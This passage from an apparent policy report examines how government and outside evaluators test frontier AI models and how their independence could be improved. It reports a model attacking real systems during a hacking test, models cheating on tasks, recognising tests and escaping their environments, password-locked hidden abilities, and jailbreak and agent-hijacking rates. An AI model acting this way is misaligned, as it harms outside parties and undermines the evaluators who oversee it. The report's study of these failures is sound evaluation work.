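If an evaluator has promised to disclose important redactions and reports none, readers can take the published evidence as roughly what the evaluator relied on, though they still depend on its judgment of which redactions were important. If the evaluator reports that a redaction did matter, readers should treat the conclusion more like expert testimony, whose reliability depends on the expert's skill and honesty. They don't have to guess whether the hidden evidence favoured the developer if the evaluator was free to state a conclusion that took it into account.

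Readers of METR's November assessment can check its speedup estimate much more easily than its claim that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. The benchmark analyses gave speedups from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR, having seen all the evidence, would still not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3. The hidden evidence does not seem to have narrowed the range much, so a reader who relied on the benchmarks alone would probably reach a similar estimate. For the 80% claim, METR weighed the competing explanations partly with evidence that Anthropic redacted, and Brinsa reports that even Anthropic's own staff had reached no consensus on how much of the speedup came from AI.

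## Government testing bodies

A parliamentary committee could only ask Anthropic for METR's full assessment, and Anthropic could refuse. A government that tests models itself doesn't have to rely on someone else's report. It can pay for the work with taxes, and it may have classified knowledge of weapons and hacking that no company has. But a state can have its own reasons to prefer a particular result, and most states still need the developer's permission to test an unreleased model.

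### Legal powers and money

Britain's AI Security Institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It has no statutory right to inspect models, so it tests unreleased models by agreement with their developers.

The American body began in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, became CAISI in June 2025, and has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. It belongs to the Commerce Department, and Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* notes that its functions are not written into law. It too tests models by agreement with their developers. In May 2026 it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that it had renegotiated its 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to reflect the Trump administration's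 priorities.

The European AI Office, part of the European Commission, has much stronger legal powers. Under Article 92 of the EU's AI Act, it can evaluate a general-purpose model when the developer's documents don't settle whether the company is complying, or when it needs to investigate risks on a European scale. The Commission can request access to the model, including its source code. A developer that doesn't provide access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The act set 2 August 2026 as the date such fines could begin.

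| | AI Security Institute (UK) | CAISI, now renamed (US) | AI Office (EU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to unreleased models | By agreement | By agreement | Can request access, with fines for refusal |
| Money | About $80 million a year | $10 million a year | Part of the Commission's budget |
| Secret expertise | Can draw on Britain's intelligence and cyber agencies | Can test in classified settings | Depends more on outside experts |
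| Publication | Publishes selected results | Stopped publishing in 2026 | Must protect trade secrets |

The British figure is inferred from ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), which puts the American budget at about one-eighth of the British one.

A right of access is useful only to a body with the expertise to use it. The AI Office hires outside specialists such as METR. In the international testing that Adan and colleagues studied, the Office is their example of a body that ran tests designed by others. If the AI Office compelled a developer to hand over a model and then ran a contractor's test on it, the result could contain the same errors as the contractor's work for other clients.

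### American testing before release

In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which set up a second route for testing models before release. Developers can choose to give the government access for up to 30 days. According to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*, the order made the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency responsible for a classified benchmark of hacking ability. The benchmark also determines which models the scheme covers, so a model with worrying knowledge of biology but ordinary hacking skills might not be covered.

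Secret tasks are useful as a second opinion because a developer can't train a model on questions it has never seen, and intelligence agencies may know of attacks that the developer's staff would never think to test. But outsiders can't examine the questions. If the agencies made a mistake like the wrong answers in FrontierMath, no mathematician or rival laboratory could notice it.

WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that the order contains no licensing requirement, mandatory testing or government veto. A company can therefore release a model after a bad test result, so the public can learn very little about how a tested model performed from its release.

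In the earlier example, a test missed 30% of capable models and never raised a false alarm. If the government could block every model that failed, a release would raise an undecided reader's probability that the model lacks the ability from 0.5 to 0.769, just as a published clean result would. If developers instead released every model that passed and 95% of those that failed, a capable model would be released with probability 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.95, or 0.965, and a release would raise the reader's probability only to 0.509.

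Publishing the results would solve much of this problem. In June, however, Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports while they put the order into effect. In a letter that month, Republican Senator Ted Budd asked the White House to let CAISI publish its research (Office of Senator Budd, 2026).

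The rules of the voluntary scheme are also private. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, reported that officials discussed them with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies at the White House in early August, and smaller laboratories were unhappy about the arrangement. The administration finalised the framework that month. It had not released the text by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

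On 29 September, Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers of control. Companies should monitor their models' abilities and alignment, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, have an independent outside auditor or evaluator assess the controls, and have an independent board committee oversee all of this.

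None of these layers is a government test. The accord could lead to more outside evaluations, but it created no new legal requirement. Trump called it "morally binding". Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, found no announced means of enforcing it. By November the administration had not said how it would monitor the companies' compliance.

In October, Trump named four officials to lead a new Super Intelligence Force, which has no statutory authority, according to *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026). In November, the testing centre had no permanent leader and was still not publishing. American developers could have the government test a model before release, but neither the order nor the accord legally required them to, and the public had no regular way to learn the results.

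### The British test of OpenAI's Astra models

In the AI Security Institute's test of GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, published in December 2026, the newer model got into Zero Energy in all 12 of its runs. If its true success rate under those conditions were below 78%, it would succeed 12 times in a row less than 5% of the time. The runs are therefore enough to show that the model succeeds reliably on that network, but not how often it would succeed on others.

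The institute's findings provide largely separate evidence for OpenAI's earlier judgment that it could not rule out the Critical level for GPT-6 Astra. The institute used its own network and test, but OpenAI provided the models, with their safeguards off. A shared weakness in elicitation could not explain a successful break-in, because weak elicitation leads evaluators to underestimate a model's capabilities.

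The main known error in the test was the institute's setup mistake, which gave the models a head start. It could have exaggerated their ability on Zero Energy, but it could not have affected tests that OpenAI had run elsewhere. If both organisations were wrong about the models' general strength, they probably made different mistakes that happened to skew their results in the same direction.

The two findings address slightly different questions, since the Critical level concerns well-defended real systems and Zero Energy was a single undefended network. The British test makes the Critical rating more plausible but doesn't establish whether either model meets the full definition.

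### Claude Mythos 5 and a real software project

In July 2026, the institute tested Claude Mythos 5 with internet access left on. The model affected real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs (21%), and one of its targets was a real software project. Assuming the runs were independent, the 95% interval for the underlying rate is about 11% to 35%, which is wide because there were so few runs.

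Anthropic and the institute each published an investigation. Anthropic would look better if the institute's faulty setup explained the attacks, while the institute would look better if the model were to blame. Where both accept that the setup was wrong and that the model also behaved badly, each concedes something against its interest. This makes their agreement more credible than two reassuring reports would be if both organisations had wanted a reassuring result.

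However, both investigations began with the same incident, so their agreement about what happened in the 43 runs does not amount to two separate measurements of how often the model attacks. The institute later took new measurements by replaying the runs and telling the model that the target was real. These replays provided evidence against an innocent misunderstanding that rereading the original records could not have provided.

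The institute's rate cannot be compared directly with the seemingly much lower rate from Anthropic's search of about 481 million transcripts, which found no further incidents of similar or greater severity. In most of those transcripts, the model presumably had no opportunity to attack a real system during a hacking test, whereas the institute's test gave its model both the task and an internet connection. A comparison would have to count only the runs in which a model with a similar task could reach the internet.

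Government and private testers can also make the same mistake. The four incidents Anthropic found in its own records began with test environments that were connected to the internet, and Mascellino reports that Meta and OpenAI disclosed tests in which models reached beyond their environments. Isolating a network from the internet is hard for anyone running this kind of test, including a public body.

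### Chinese models that anyone can download

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, publishes the weights of its main models, so CAISI can run them on its own computers without asking the company. DeepSeek can't limit the testing time, withdraw the model or require its approval of the report.

In September 2025, CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. When it used a common jailbreak, a technique for getting around a model's refusals, DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models. Agents based on R1-0528 were also on average 12 times as likely as the American frontier models to follow malicious instructions meant to divert them from a user's task.

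DeepSeek said that R1-0528's overall performance was approaching that of leading models such as OpenAI's o3. CAISI found that American models had a clear lead, and that the best one solved over 20% more software and hacking tasks than DeepSeek's best. These claims conflict less than they seem to, because CAISI's comparison included GPT-5, which OpenAI released after DeepSeek made its claim, and the two organisations used different sets of tasks.

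*US to evaluate upcoming models* reports that CAISI later tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine public benchmarks and an internal one called PortBench. Anyone with enough computing power can download the model and repeat the public tests. If CAISI had chosen unfavourable settings, a university or DeepSeek itself could show this by rerunning those tests with better settings. Nobody outside CAISI can check the PortBench result this way.

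That possibility matters because the tester's government wants American companies to win. The *CAISI Letter* (2026) from the Office of Senator Budd praises CAISI for publicly showing how Chinese models compare with American ones, as part of the "fight to maintain American leadership in AI". National interest could affect which benchmarks a tester chooses or what its report emphasizes, even if every score is right. For example, the results of a jailbreak comparison depend on whether each model runs with the filters its company normally adds, because a downloaded model has only its built-in protections.

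Open weights give evaluators access to a model but don't ensure that they elicit its best performance. CAISI had no help from DeepSeek's engineers, so it might have missed a setup that would have improved the model's scores. That would exaggerate the American lead, and it could also make a dangerous model look harmless. Because CAISI is concerned with national security, it has a reason to elicit the model's full abilities, which partly offsets its country's interest in a flattering comparison.

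### Two governments and OpenAI's o1

The American and British institutes tested OpenAI's o1 together before its release in December 2024. Each used its own hacking challenges.

| Tester | Hacking tasks | o1 | Best earlier model tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| American institute | 40 public challenges | 45% | 35% |
| British institute | "Apprentice" tasks from a set of 47 public and private challenges | 36% | 46% |

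The institutes disagreed about whether o1 was ahead of earlier models. Its lead in the American tests was only four tasks, 18 against 14, so a little luck could account for much of it. The institutes also used different kinds of tasks, and a model that is unusually good at codebreaking, for example, will do better on a set with many codebreaking problems.

OpenAI rated the risk from o1's hacking ability as low. Neither government result clearly contradicts this, since o1 failed more than half the tasks in both tests. Readers might still have concluded that the new model was a real advance in hacking from the American test alone, or the opposite from the British test alone. Having both results was useful because their disagreement showed how uncertain the comparison between models was.

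### Joint testing by the international network

Governments have also tried to test models together on a larger scale. A network of AI safety institutes founded in 2024, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, has ten members, including Britain, the United States, the EU, Japan, Singapore and Kenya. It has published three joint exercises.

In the first exercise, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, whose weights were public. They found that small differences in method could change the results, as could the techniques used to make the model run more efficiently. One such technique stores the model's weights with fewer digits, which saves memory but can slightly change its answers. Two institutes may therefore report testing the same model but have run versions that behave differently.

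In later exercises, participants divided the work more than they repeated each other's measurements. Adan and colleagues report that in the 2025 exercise on AI agents, Kenya's researchers built tasks about fraud, phishing and impersonation and translated test data into Kiswahili, while Singapore and Britain led the main testing and analysis. Kenya's contribution made the questions more varied and could uncover failures that a test written in English would miss, but it did not provide a separate Kenyan measurement to compare with the others.

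Ten institutes' names on a report are weak evidence that all ten obtained the same result. A reader needs to know how many of them ran the model, and whether they used the same tasks and settings.

*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, completed in 2026, is the first guidance for outside evaluators from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. It describes how evaluators can come to disagree, both in producing a model's answers and in marking them. Evaluators can get different answers because they word the prompts differently or change the inference settings, which control how the model generates text. They can also mark identical answers differently if they use different rubrics or graders.

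The guidance recommends that evaluators always keep scoring comparable across models, but it allows more freedom in prompting because the best prompt for one model may work badly on another. Identical prompts can make a comparison less fair when the goal is to measure a model's full ability.

Marking answers the same way makes the institutes' scores easier to compare, but any flaw in the marking method could affect all of them. The network recommends checking automatic marking against human judgments on a representative sample, which could reveal a faulty grader where comparing the institutes' scores could not.

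Differences between institutes' scores reflect only the errors that the institutes don't share. Suppose ten institutes test a model. Their scores typically vary by 3 points around their average because of local choices, and a faulty answer key lowers all of them by 10 points. Averaging the scores cuts the typical local error to about 1 point, but the average is still about 10 points too low, and the close agreement would make a careful reader more confident in it.

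Large differences between institutes' scores are informative too, because they set a minimum for how far off a single laboratory's result can be. If institutes of similar skill get scores 8 points apart on the same model and tasks, a developer's 5-point improvement over its last model may mean little unless it kept its own settings constant. Joint testing finds this kind of error best when the institutes run the test separately before agreeing on common settings.

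The guidance leaves out tests of AI agents, safeguards and models' tendencies, though it notes that many of its practices also apply to agents. Governments have reported some of their most serious findings in these areas. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) says that the network will pay particular attention to agents in its next guidance.

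### Political pressure on the tester

A change of government can change a public institute's purpose. When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the U.S. AI Safety Institute as CAISI in 2025, he said it would "evaluate and enhance U.S. innovation". *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that he also said national security had been used for too long as a pretext for censorship and regulation. Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) reports that the institute would still look for vulnerabilities but give more attention to AI's commercial potential.

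Britain made a similar change a few months earlier, when its AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute. The government said the institute would focus on serious risks such as cyber-attacks and weapons, not on bias. On the same day, it announced an agreement with Anthropic to explore using Claude in public services.

Neither change makes a hacking score wrong, but a narrower mandate affects what the institute tests. If developers neglect the same topics, the public loses a second opinion on them. Reuel and colleagues found that developers' reports already cover bias much less fully than outside studies do.

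Political pressure can also affect who leads a testing body. The Trump administration removed CAISI's new director, a former Anthropic researcher, within days of his appointment in April 2026. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of CAISI's parent institute has since also served as acting director. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked CAISI officials to report informally to a White House office.

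Critics in that story fear that officials will soften findings to please the technology industry. Others think that closeness to the president could bring the centre more attention and money. Both could be true, since a better-funded centre might find more dangers but have less freedom to tell the public about them.

The complete halt in publication is at least easier for readers to interpret than selective publication would be. If the centre publishes nothing, regardless of what it finds, its silence about a model is no evidence either way. If it resumed publishing only its results on Chinese models, readers would learn about those models but could not treat the lack of criticism of American ones as reassurance.

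Governments are also customers. When Anthropic wanted to offer Claude Mythos Preview to about 70 more organisations in 2026, the White House opposed the plan. *US to evaluate upcoming models* attributes the objection to national security and to concern about whether Anthropic had enough computing power to serve both its existing users and the government. Transformer reports that senior officials had pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic to regain access to its models.

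A government that wants to use a model could be tempted to play down its faults, while one that wants to keep a scarce model for itself might stress the danger of letting others have it. The direction of a government's bias is therefore harder to predict than that of a company selling its own product, and readers can't correct for it just by trusting alarming results more.

Developers can also influence a public tester's budget. OpenAI has asked American policymakers to give the centre more money and support. The centre has $10 million a year and no statutory protection, so it has reason to value the support of the companies it examines. OpenAI's request may still be sincere, and a stronger tester could cause the company trouble.

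### Which ties a government can cut

Tax funding removes a government institute's most obvious tie to developers, because the institute doesn't need their contracts to pay its staff. It can also study questions that no customer would pay to have answered. But in the factory audits described earlier, reports differed by only 8% depending on who paid. If the effect is similarly small for AI evaluations, tax funding matters less than whether the institute can get the right version of the model and run it well.

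In Britain and the United States, government institutes still depend largely on developers for access. A developer that dislikes a report can decline to cooperate next time, and the institute can then test only what the public can use. The EU's powers would weaken that threat if the AI Office used them and had staff capable of running demanding tests. The threat doesn't apply to openly released models, because any competent tester in any country can examine them without the developer's cooperation.

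A tester's government status does much less to prevent errors that come from the model itself. The second International AI Safety Report, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), warns that testing before release has become harder because models more often recognise tests and exploit loopholes in them. Classified tasks might be harder to recognise than public ones, but their secrecy also makes this difficult for outsiders to check.

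A public institute may need a minister's approval instead of a company's. This could seriously weaken its evidence about domestic developers, especially where the government sees their success as its own. Britain's institute is currently a better source of public confirmation than CAISI, its American counterpart, because it has more money and still publishes detailed results, including an account of a test that went wrong because of its own mistake. But American officials stopped CAISI's reports with an instruction, and no British statute would prevent ministers from doing the same.

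## Arrangements that could make outside assessments count as confirmation

Government testing replaces some ties to developers with ties to ministers, so changing who does the testing isn't enough to make it independent. Other arrangements can weaken a particular tie no matter who runs the test. For example, someone other than the developer could choose the evaluator, or the evaluator could have a legal right to publish its findings.

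In the earlier example, one fault hides the ability from both tests in 20% of capable models, and two clean results bring the probability that a model lacks the ability to 0.825. If a new arrangement cut that share to 5% while each test still missed 240 of the 800 capable models, the shared fault would account for 40 of each test's misses. Each test would miss another 200 of the remaining 760 models on its own, and both would miss about 53 of the same models by chance. About 93 capable models would then pass both tests, and the probability would rise to 0.896, although neither test had become more accurate.

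An arrangement can make an outside assessment count as confirmation only if it removes the link to the developer that causes their shared errors. For example, tax funding won't fix a faulty test harness, and improving the harness won't help if the developer can block the report.

| Arrangement | Dependence it reduces | Dependence it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled or public funding | The evaluator's need for the developer's next payment | Access, shared training and methods |
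| Assignment by someone other than the developer | The developer's power to pick a lenient evaluator | Access, shared training and methods |
| Legal right of access | The developer's power to withhold models and records | Reliance on the developer's staff to explain them |
| Legal right to publish | The developer's power to block or delay findings | Errors in the findings |
| Privately held tasks | Training on the answers or tuning to the test | Mistakes in the tasks |
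| Separate elicitation before any exchange of methods | Faults in the developer's prompts and harness | Models that recognise tests |
| Registration before testing begins | Selective publication | Weak tests |
| Cooling-off periods | The evaluator's hope of a job at the developer | A shared outlook |
| Repeat checks by a second evaluator | Careless or slanted reporting | Faults common to both evaluators |
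| Developers testing each other | The outsider's lack of skill and computing power | The industry's common interests and ideas |

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on several of these arrangements comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, highly polluting factories there have had to submit a yearly audit of their emissions to the state regulator, and many hired a private firm to do it. For the 2009 and 2010 audits, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues randomly divided 473 of these factories into two groups (*Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). The 240 control factories kept choosing and paying their own auditors.

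For the other 233 factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them from a central pool. The flat fee of 45,000 rupees per audit was enough to cover the measurements. Control factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees, less than a proper audit cost. Staff from engineering colleges also repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the researchers tied pay to accuracy. The more accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

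Late in the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at some control factories. The control auditors had reported 7% of airborne particle readings as above the legal limit, while the colleges found 59% above it. The auditors had reported 73% of these readings as just below the limit (75% to 100% of it), while the colleges found 19% in that range. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as legal.

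In the group with the new rules, auditors were about 80% less likely to file a false reading of this kind. Auditing firms that worked in both groups at once reported more violations where the new rules applied, so the improvement didn't depend on finding better auditors.

The change made a "legal" report much stronger evidence. If auditors never reported a legal reading as illegal, control auditors passed about 65% of illegal readings, which gives a "legal" report a likelihood ratio of about 1.5. Auditors under the new rules passed about 14%, which gives a ratio of about 7.

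Factories under the new rules also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. Most of the drop was in water pollution and came from the dirtiest factories, which faced the harshest penalties, so the share of readings within the limits hardly changed. A few very dirty control factories account for part of the difference. Capping the most extreme readings reduced the drop to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

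Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so they can't say how much each one contributed. Accuracy pay may have had its own effect, because reported pollution in the group with the new rules jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when that pay began, after falling for a year. But every auditor in the group started receiving it at the same time, so something else could have caused the jump.

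Under the old system, auditors needed a new certificate every two years, could lose it for false reports, and could not audit the same factory more than three years in a row. Auditors still invented readings, probably because the factory chose the next auditor. Rotation is often proposed for AI evaluators too, but the Gujarat record suggests that it achieves little if the developer picks the replacement.

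### How far the Gujarat results apply to AI

An AI evaluator that depends on developers for contracts has some of the same incentives as the control auditors. But there is no sign that AI evaluators invent results as those auditors did, so removing the incentive should improve their reports by much less. The international factory audits described earlier, where reported violations differed by 8% depending on who paid, may be a better guide to the size of the effect.

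The experiment also provides little evidence about shared methods, because auditors and colleges measured pollution with the same technology and standard procedures. If those procedures had produced readings that were too low, the two groups would have agreed on the wrong figure. Gujarat's auditors knew how to take a correct reading and often chose not to, whereas AI evaluators may try hard to find an ability and still miss it.

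Random assignment was easy in Gujarat because 42 audit firms took part in the first year and 34 in the second, and their work was fairly standard. But few organisations can test whether a frontier model would help someone make biological weapons. AI tests can also be harder to repeat than pollution readings, which took a visit. A long test of an AI agent can take weeks to repeat and requires the same model checkpoint.

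Finally, Gujarat's regulator acted on what it learned. It had cut off water or electricity to about 10% of the factories in the year before the study, so they had reason to clean up once auditors began to report truthfully. A developer that can release its model whatever the result has less reason to respond. More honest reports would still inform the public, but we shouldn't expect them to make models safer unless a bad result carries some penalty.

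### Payment, assignment and cooling-off periods

Koivula and Tlaie suggest that each developer contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI to a common fund. They estimate that each of the largest companies would contribute $10 million to $50 million at 2025 spending levels. At that rate, the cost to developers is a weak objection, and a single one of these companies' contributions would at least match the yearly budget of the American government's testing centre.

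Who should control the fund is harder to settle. Koivula and Tlaie want the Frontier Model Forum to start it and an independent nonprofit to run it, with advice from industry and civil society. Kalkar and colleagues want a law that makes companies pay but gives them no say in running the fund. Their version reduces dependence on companies more, because companies can stop paying into a voluntary fund. Kalkar and colleagues cite the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's decisions about users' posts. Meta put $130 million into a trust for the board and can't take it back, but the board still needs Meta to add more money.

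Pooled funding does little for independence if developers can still choose among the evaluators it pays. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks that failed to get a top rating for a security from one agency could try another. Kalkar and colleagues propose that a committee assign evaluators, using rotation or competitive bidding among those qualified for the job. A developer could object to a documented conflict of interest or a lack of skill, but could not name a replacement. Limiting the pool to qualified evaluators avoids the main risk of a pure lottery, which might assign biologists to test a model's hacking ability.

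Evaluators would also be paid for finishing agreed stages of the work, with no bonus for a favourable result or for finding more failures. Ruling out a bonus for failures matters because some evaluators may gain attention and donations from alarming findings.

Assigning evaluators doesn't require a common fund. Britain's financial regulator can appoint an outside expert to review a bank and make the bank pay for the review. But if all the qualified evaluators use the same methods, choosing one over another does little to reduce the errors they share.

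Brundage and colleagues propose cooling-off periods for people who move between developers and auditors, in both directions. This would make evaluators less likely to go easy on a future employer, but it wouldn't change how a former employee thinks about testing. Testers would also lose expertise while they waited. Kalkar and colleagues put the average gap between a leading laboratory's model releases at about two months, so a tester who sat out a year would miss about six releases.

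Developers have their own reason to want cooling-off periods, which *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* lists among the ways to stop evaluators from carrying trade secrets to a competitor. Barring evaluators from joining any developer for a year protects both the secrets and the assessment's independence, though fewer people may take the job.

### Rights of access and publication

A right of access needs a way to settle disputes over what an evaluator needs. In the design by Kalkar and colleagues, the evaluator lists the evidence it wants and an oversight body decides whether the request is proportionate. The developer can offer an alternative, and an arbitrator makes the final decision. The EU's Digital Services Act has a similar procedure for researchers who want data from online platforms.

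If the evidence still doesn't arrive, the evaluator can report that it had too little to reach a conclusion. Without that option, an evaluator that found no problems because it saw almost no evidence might publish what looks like a clean result, and developers would then gain by withholding records.

The EU may soon define its access powers more precisely. In April, the Future of Life Institute (2026) welcomed draft rules that would let the European Commission obtain a model's weights, inspect the systems that run it, and use every level of access the provider gives its employees. The institute argued clear rules would avoid long court battles. These powers would help the Commission, but not evaluators in general.

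Wider access creates security risks, because anyone who can copy a model's weights might leak them or have them stolen. The developer can reduce the risk by keeping evaluators on site, vetting them, supervising their work and limiting what they take away. But a law would also have to bar developers from using security as a reason to hide a finding.

Delay is a problem too. If an arbitrator takes three months to decide, the developer may have released another model by then. Standing rules for routine requests, such as access to logs and raw reasoning, would leave only unusual cases for arbitration.

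Kalkar and colleagues propose giving the full report to the developer and the oversight body, and publishing a statement of the assessment's scope, result and limits. The developer could correct mistakes and dispute conclusions but couldn't suppress the statement. The public would still depend on the oversight body to notice if the evidence didn't support the statement.

Some evaluators already set terms like these by contract, though this protects only evaluators that developers are willing to hire. SecureBio does not let developers remove results to hide a model's performance or an unfavourable finding. It withholds dangerous biological details and protected intellectual property, and tells readers whether the omissions materially affect its conclusions.

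Uninvited testers need a different protection, since a developer could close their accounts or sue them for breaking its terms of use. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, recommend a safe harbour, or legal protection for good-faith testing. It would require little of developers and let outsiders choose their own questions, but it wouldn't give them access to unreleased models or models without safeguards.

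### Private tasks and separate methods

Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, model how well a test question distinguishes between leading models. They write its discriminating power as

φ(θ − c) × (1 − z),

where θ is the question's difficulty, c is the ability of the best models, and z runs from 0 to 1 and measures how far the question has become predictable to developers or models. The function φ is highest when difficulty matches ability, so a question loses value when it becomes too easy. A question with z = 0.5 has lost half of its remaining value.

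Publishing the questions raises z, so Esposito and Zhang recommend keeping them secret and publishing how experts wrote and checked them, which doesn't raise z. A reader can then judge the method without seeing the questions. Open procedures might not have exposed the wrong answers in FrontierMath, though, because Epoch AI found those by examining the problems. An evaluator that keeps its questions secret should therefore let outside experts check a sample under a confidentiality agreement.

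Private tasks are expensive to replace. Esposito and Zhang argue that the cost of a useful question rises faster and faster as models improve, because fewer people can write one. Their evidence on experts' pay comes from micro1, a company that supplies such experts and so benefits if buyers believe they are scarce. Their basic point is still plausible, and it supports spending public money on tasks that several evaluators can use. But evaluators that use the same tasks will make the same errors, so each should also keep some tasks of its own.

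The Frontier Model Forum (2025) says third-party assessment can both confirm a developer's claims and add "methodological independence." An evaluator can do both if it tests the model its own way and records the scores before reading the developer's guide, then uses the guide for a second round of tests.

Suppose the second round uses the developer's harness, and 170 capable models pass both that round and the developer's test. In the first round, the evaluator used a cruder method that misses 40% of capable models, but its errors are unrelated to those of the other two tests. It therefore misses 68 of the 170. If all three results are clean, the probability that the model lacks the ability is 800/868, or 0.922. Without the second round, the probability would have been 0.893.

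The evaluator could save time by using the second method only on tasks the model failed in the first round. This order works fully only once with the same staff, because they will remember the developer's guide when the next model arrives. Someone who hasn't read the guide should therefore run the first round each time.

### Registered plans and repeat checks

Readers can count missing reports only if they know which tests evaluators started. Kalkar and colleagues propose that evaluators record a plan before testing that states the question, the model version, the methods and the evidence they need. Evaluators could change the plan later if they explained why, and their reports would distinguish planned tests from exploration done afterward.

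The plan prevents an evaluator from running ten kinds of test and presenting the two cleanest as the whole study. It shouldn't prevent evaluators from investigating unexpected results. METR couldn't have planned for the amount of cheating it saw from GPT-5.6 Sol, and counting the cheating in three ways was more informative than using a single measure chosen in advance would have been.

A public register might reveal that a company has a new model, so the registrar could keep each entry secret until the model is released or a fixed period ends, whichever comes first. Without the time limit, a developer might cancel a model's release after an alarming test and use the model internally, and the record would never become public.

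Repeat checks deter careless work only if evaluators expect them. At Gujarat's rate of 20%, an evaluator that cut corners once would have a 20% chance of having that evaluation repeated, and one that did so in five evaluations would have a 67% chance of having at least one repeated. AI evaluators publish few large studies a year, so checkers may need to repeat a higher share, perhaps starting with the findings that matter most to a release.

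A second evaluator could expose false scores with little effort by rerunning a few tasks and rereading some of the original logs, without repeating the whole evaluation. It would have to use a different method to find a weakness in the original one. Kalkar and colleagues propose setting aside part of the common fund for such work and giving neither the companies nor the first evaluator a veto over it.

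### Testing the evaluators

Laboratories that analyse blood or DNA take proficiency tests, in which an organiser sends them samples whose contents it knows and scores their answers. Kalkar and colleagues recommend proficiency tests for AI evaluators too. They suggest hiding some test cases in routine work, because people who know they are being examined may take more care than usual.

In AI evaluation, the equivalent of a known sample is a model whose abilities the organiser already knows. For example, an organiser could train a model to fail at hacking unless the prompt contains a password, then ask evaluators what the model can do. Anthropic's hidden-objective experiment was a small exercise of this kind.

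Such tests could also measure whether a developer and an outside evaluator fail to detect an ability in the same models. Suppose both examine 100 models that have the ability, and each misses it in 30. They should both miss it in about nine of the same models if their errors are independent, and in about 21 if they share the fault in the earlier example. With only 20 models, at the same miss rate, the expected numbers are about two and four. Independent testers would have four or more misses in common about 10% of the time, so a trial that small often couldn't show whether their errors were independent.

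When the organiser of a scheme for testing laboratories doesn't know a sample's true value, it may score the laboratories against their average, so a mistake that most of them make counts as correct. An AI scheme would have the same weakness if it judged evaluators by whether they agreed with one another. American rules forbid medical laboratories to discuss test samples with each other before they submit their results. For much the same reason, evaluators should finish a first round of testing before they see the developer's methods.

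The results would apply to real models only if deliberately hidden abilities resemble those that are naturally hard to elicit. A password might be easier to get around than a real gap in elicitation, or much harder. Evaluators may also recognise a small research model as a test. Large, realistic models would be costly, and few organisations other than the developers could make them, so the scheme would need the developers' help.

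Passing also shows only that an evaluator can find the kinds of ability the organiser thought to hide. Kalkar and colleagues therefore treat the evaluator's skill and the method's validity as separate questions.

### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

Other developers are the outsiders most likely to have the skill and computing power for a demanding test. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models and published the results that August. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, while OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Both companies relaxed some outer safeguards that would have interfered with the tests.

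Anthropic found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 cooperated with simulated misuse more readily than its own models did, while o3 behaved about as well as Claude or better. OpenAI found that the Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the questions in tests for invented facts, so they gave few false answers.

Each company used tests it had built for its own models, so a flaw in one company's tests was less likely to affect both companies' results. Anthropic's praise for o3 is also more credible because it went against Anthropic's commercial interest. Its criticism of GPT-4o deserves more caution, but anyone with access to the public model could try to reproduce the findings behind it.

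When companies evaluate each other's models, they may be lenient, because a company that embarrasses its rival can expect the same in return. Anthropic and OpenAI also both gain if the public concludes that the industry checks itself well. They share a professional outlook too, since Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI. The models were already public, so the results came too late to affect their release.

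Testing unreleased models would solve the timing problem but give a competitor an early look at them. A safer option would be for each company to send its private tasks to a neutral evaluator, who would run them on the other's model and publish the scores.

### Current standards, laws and bills

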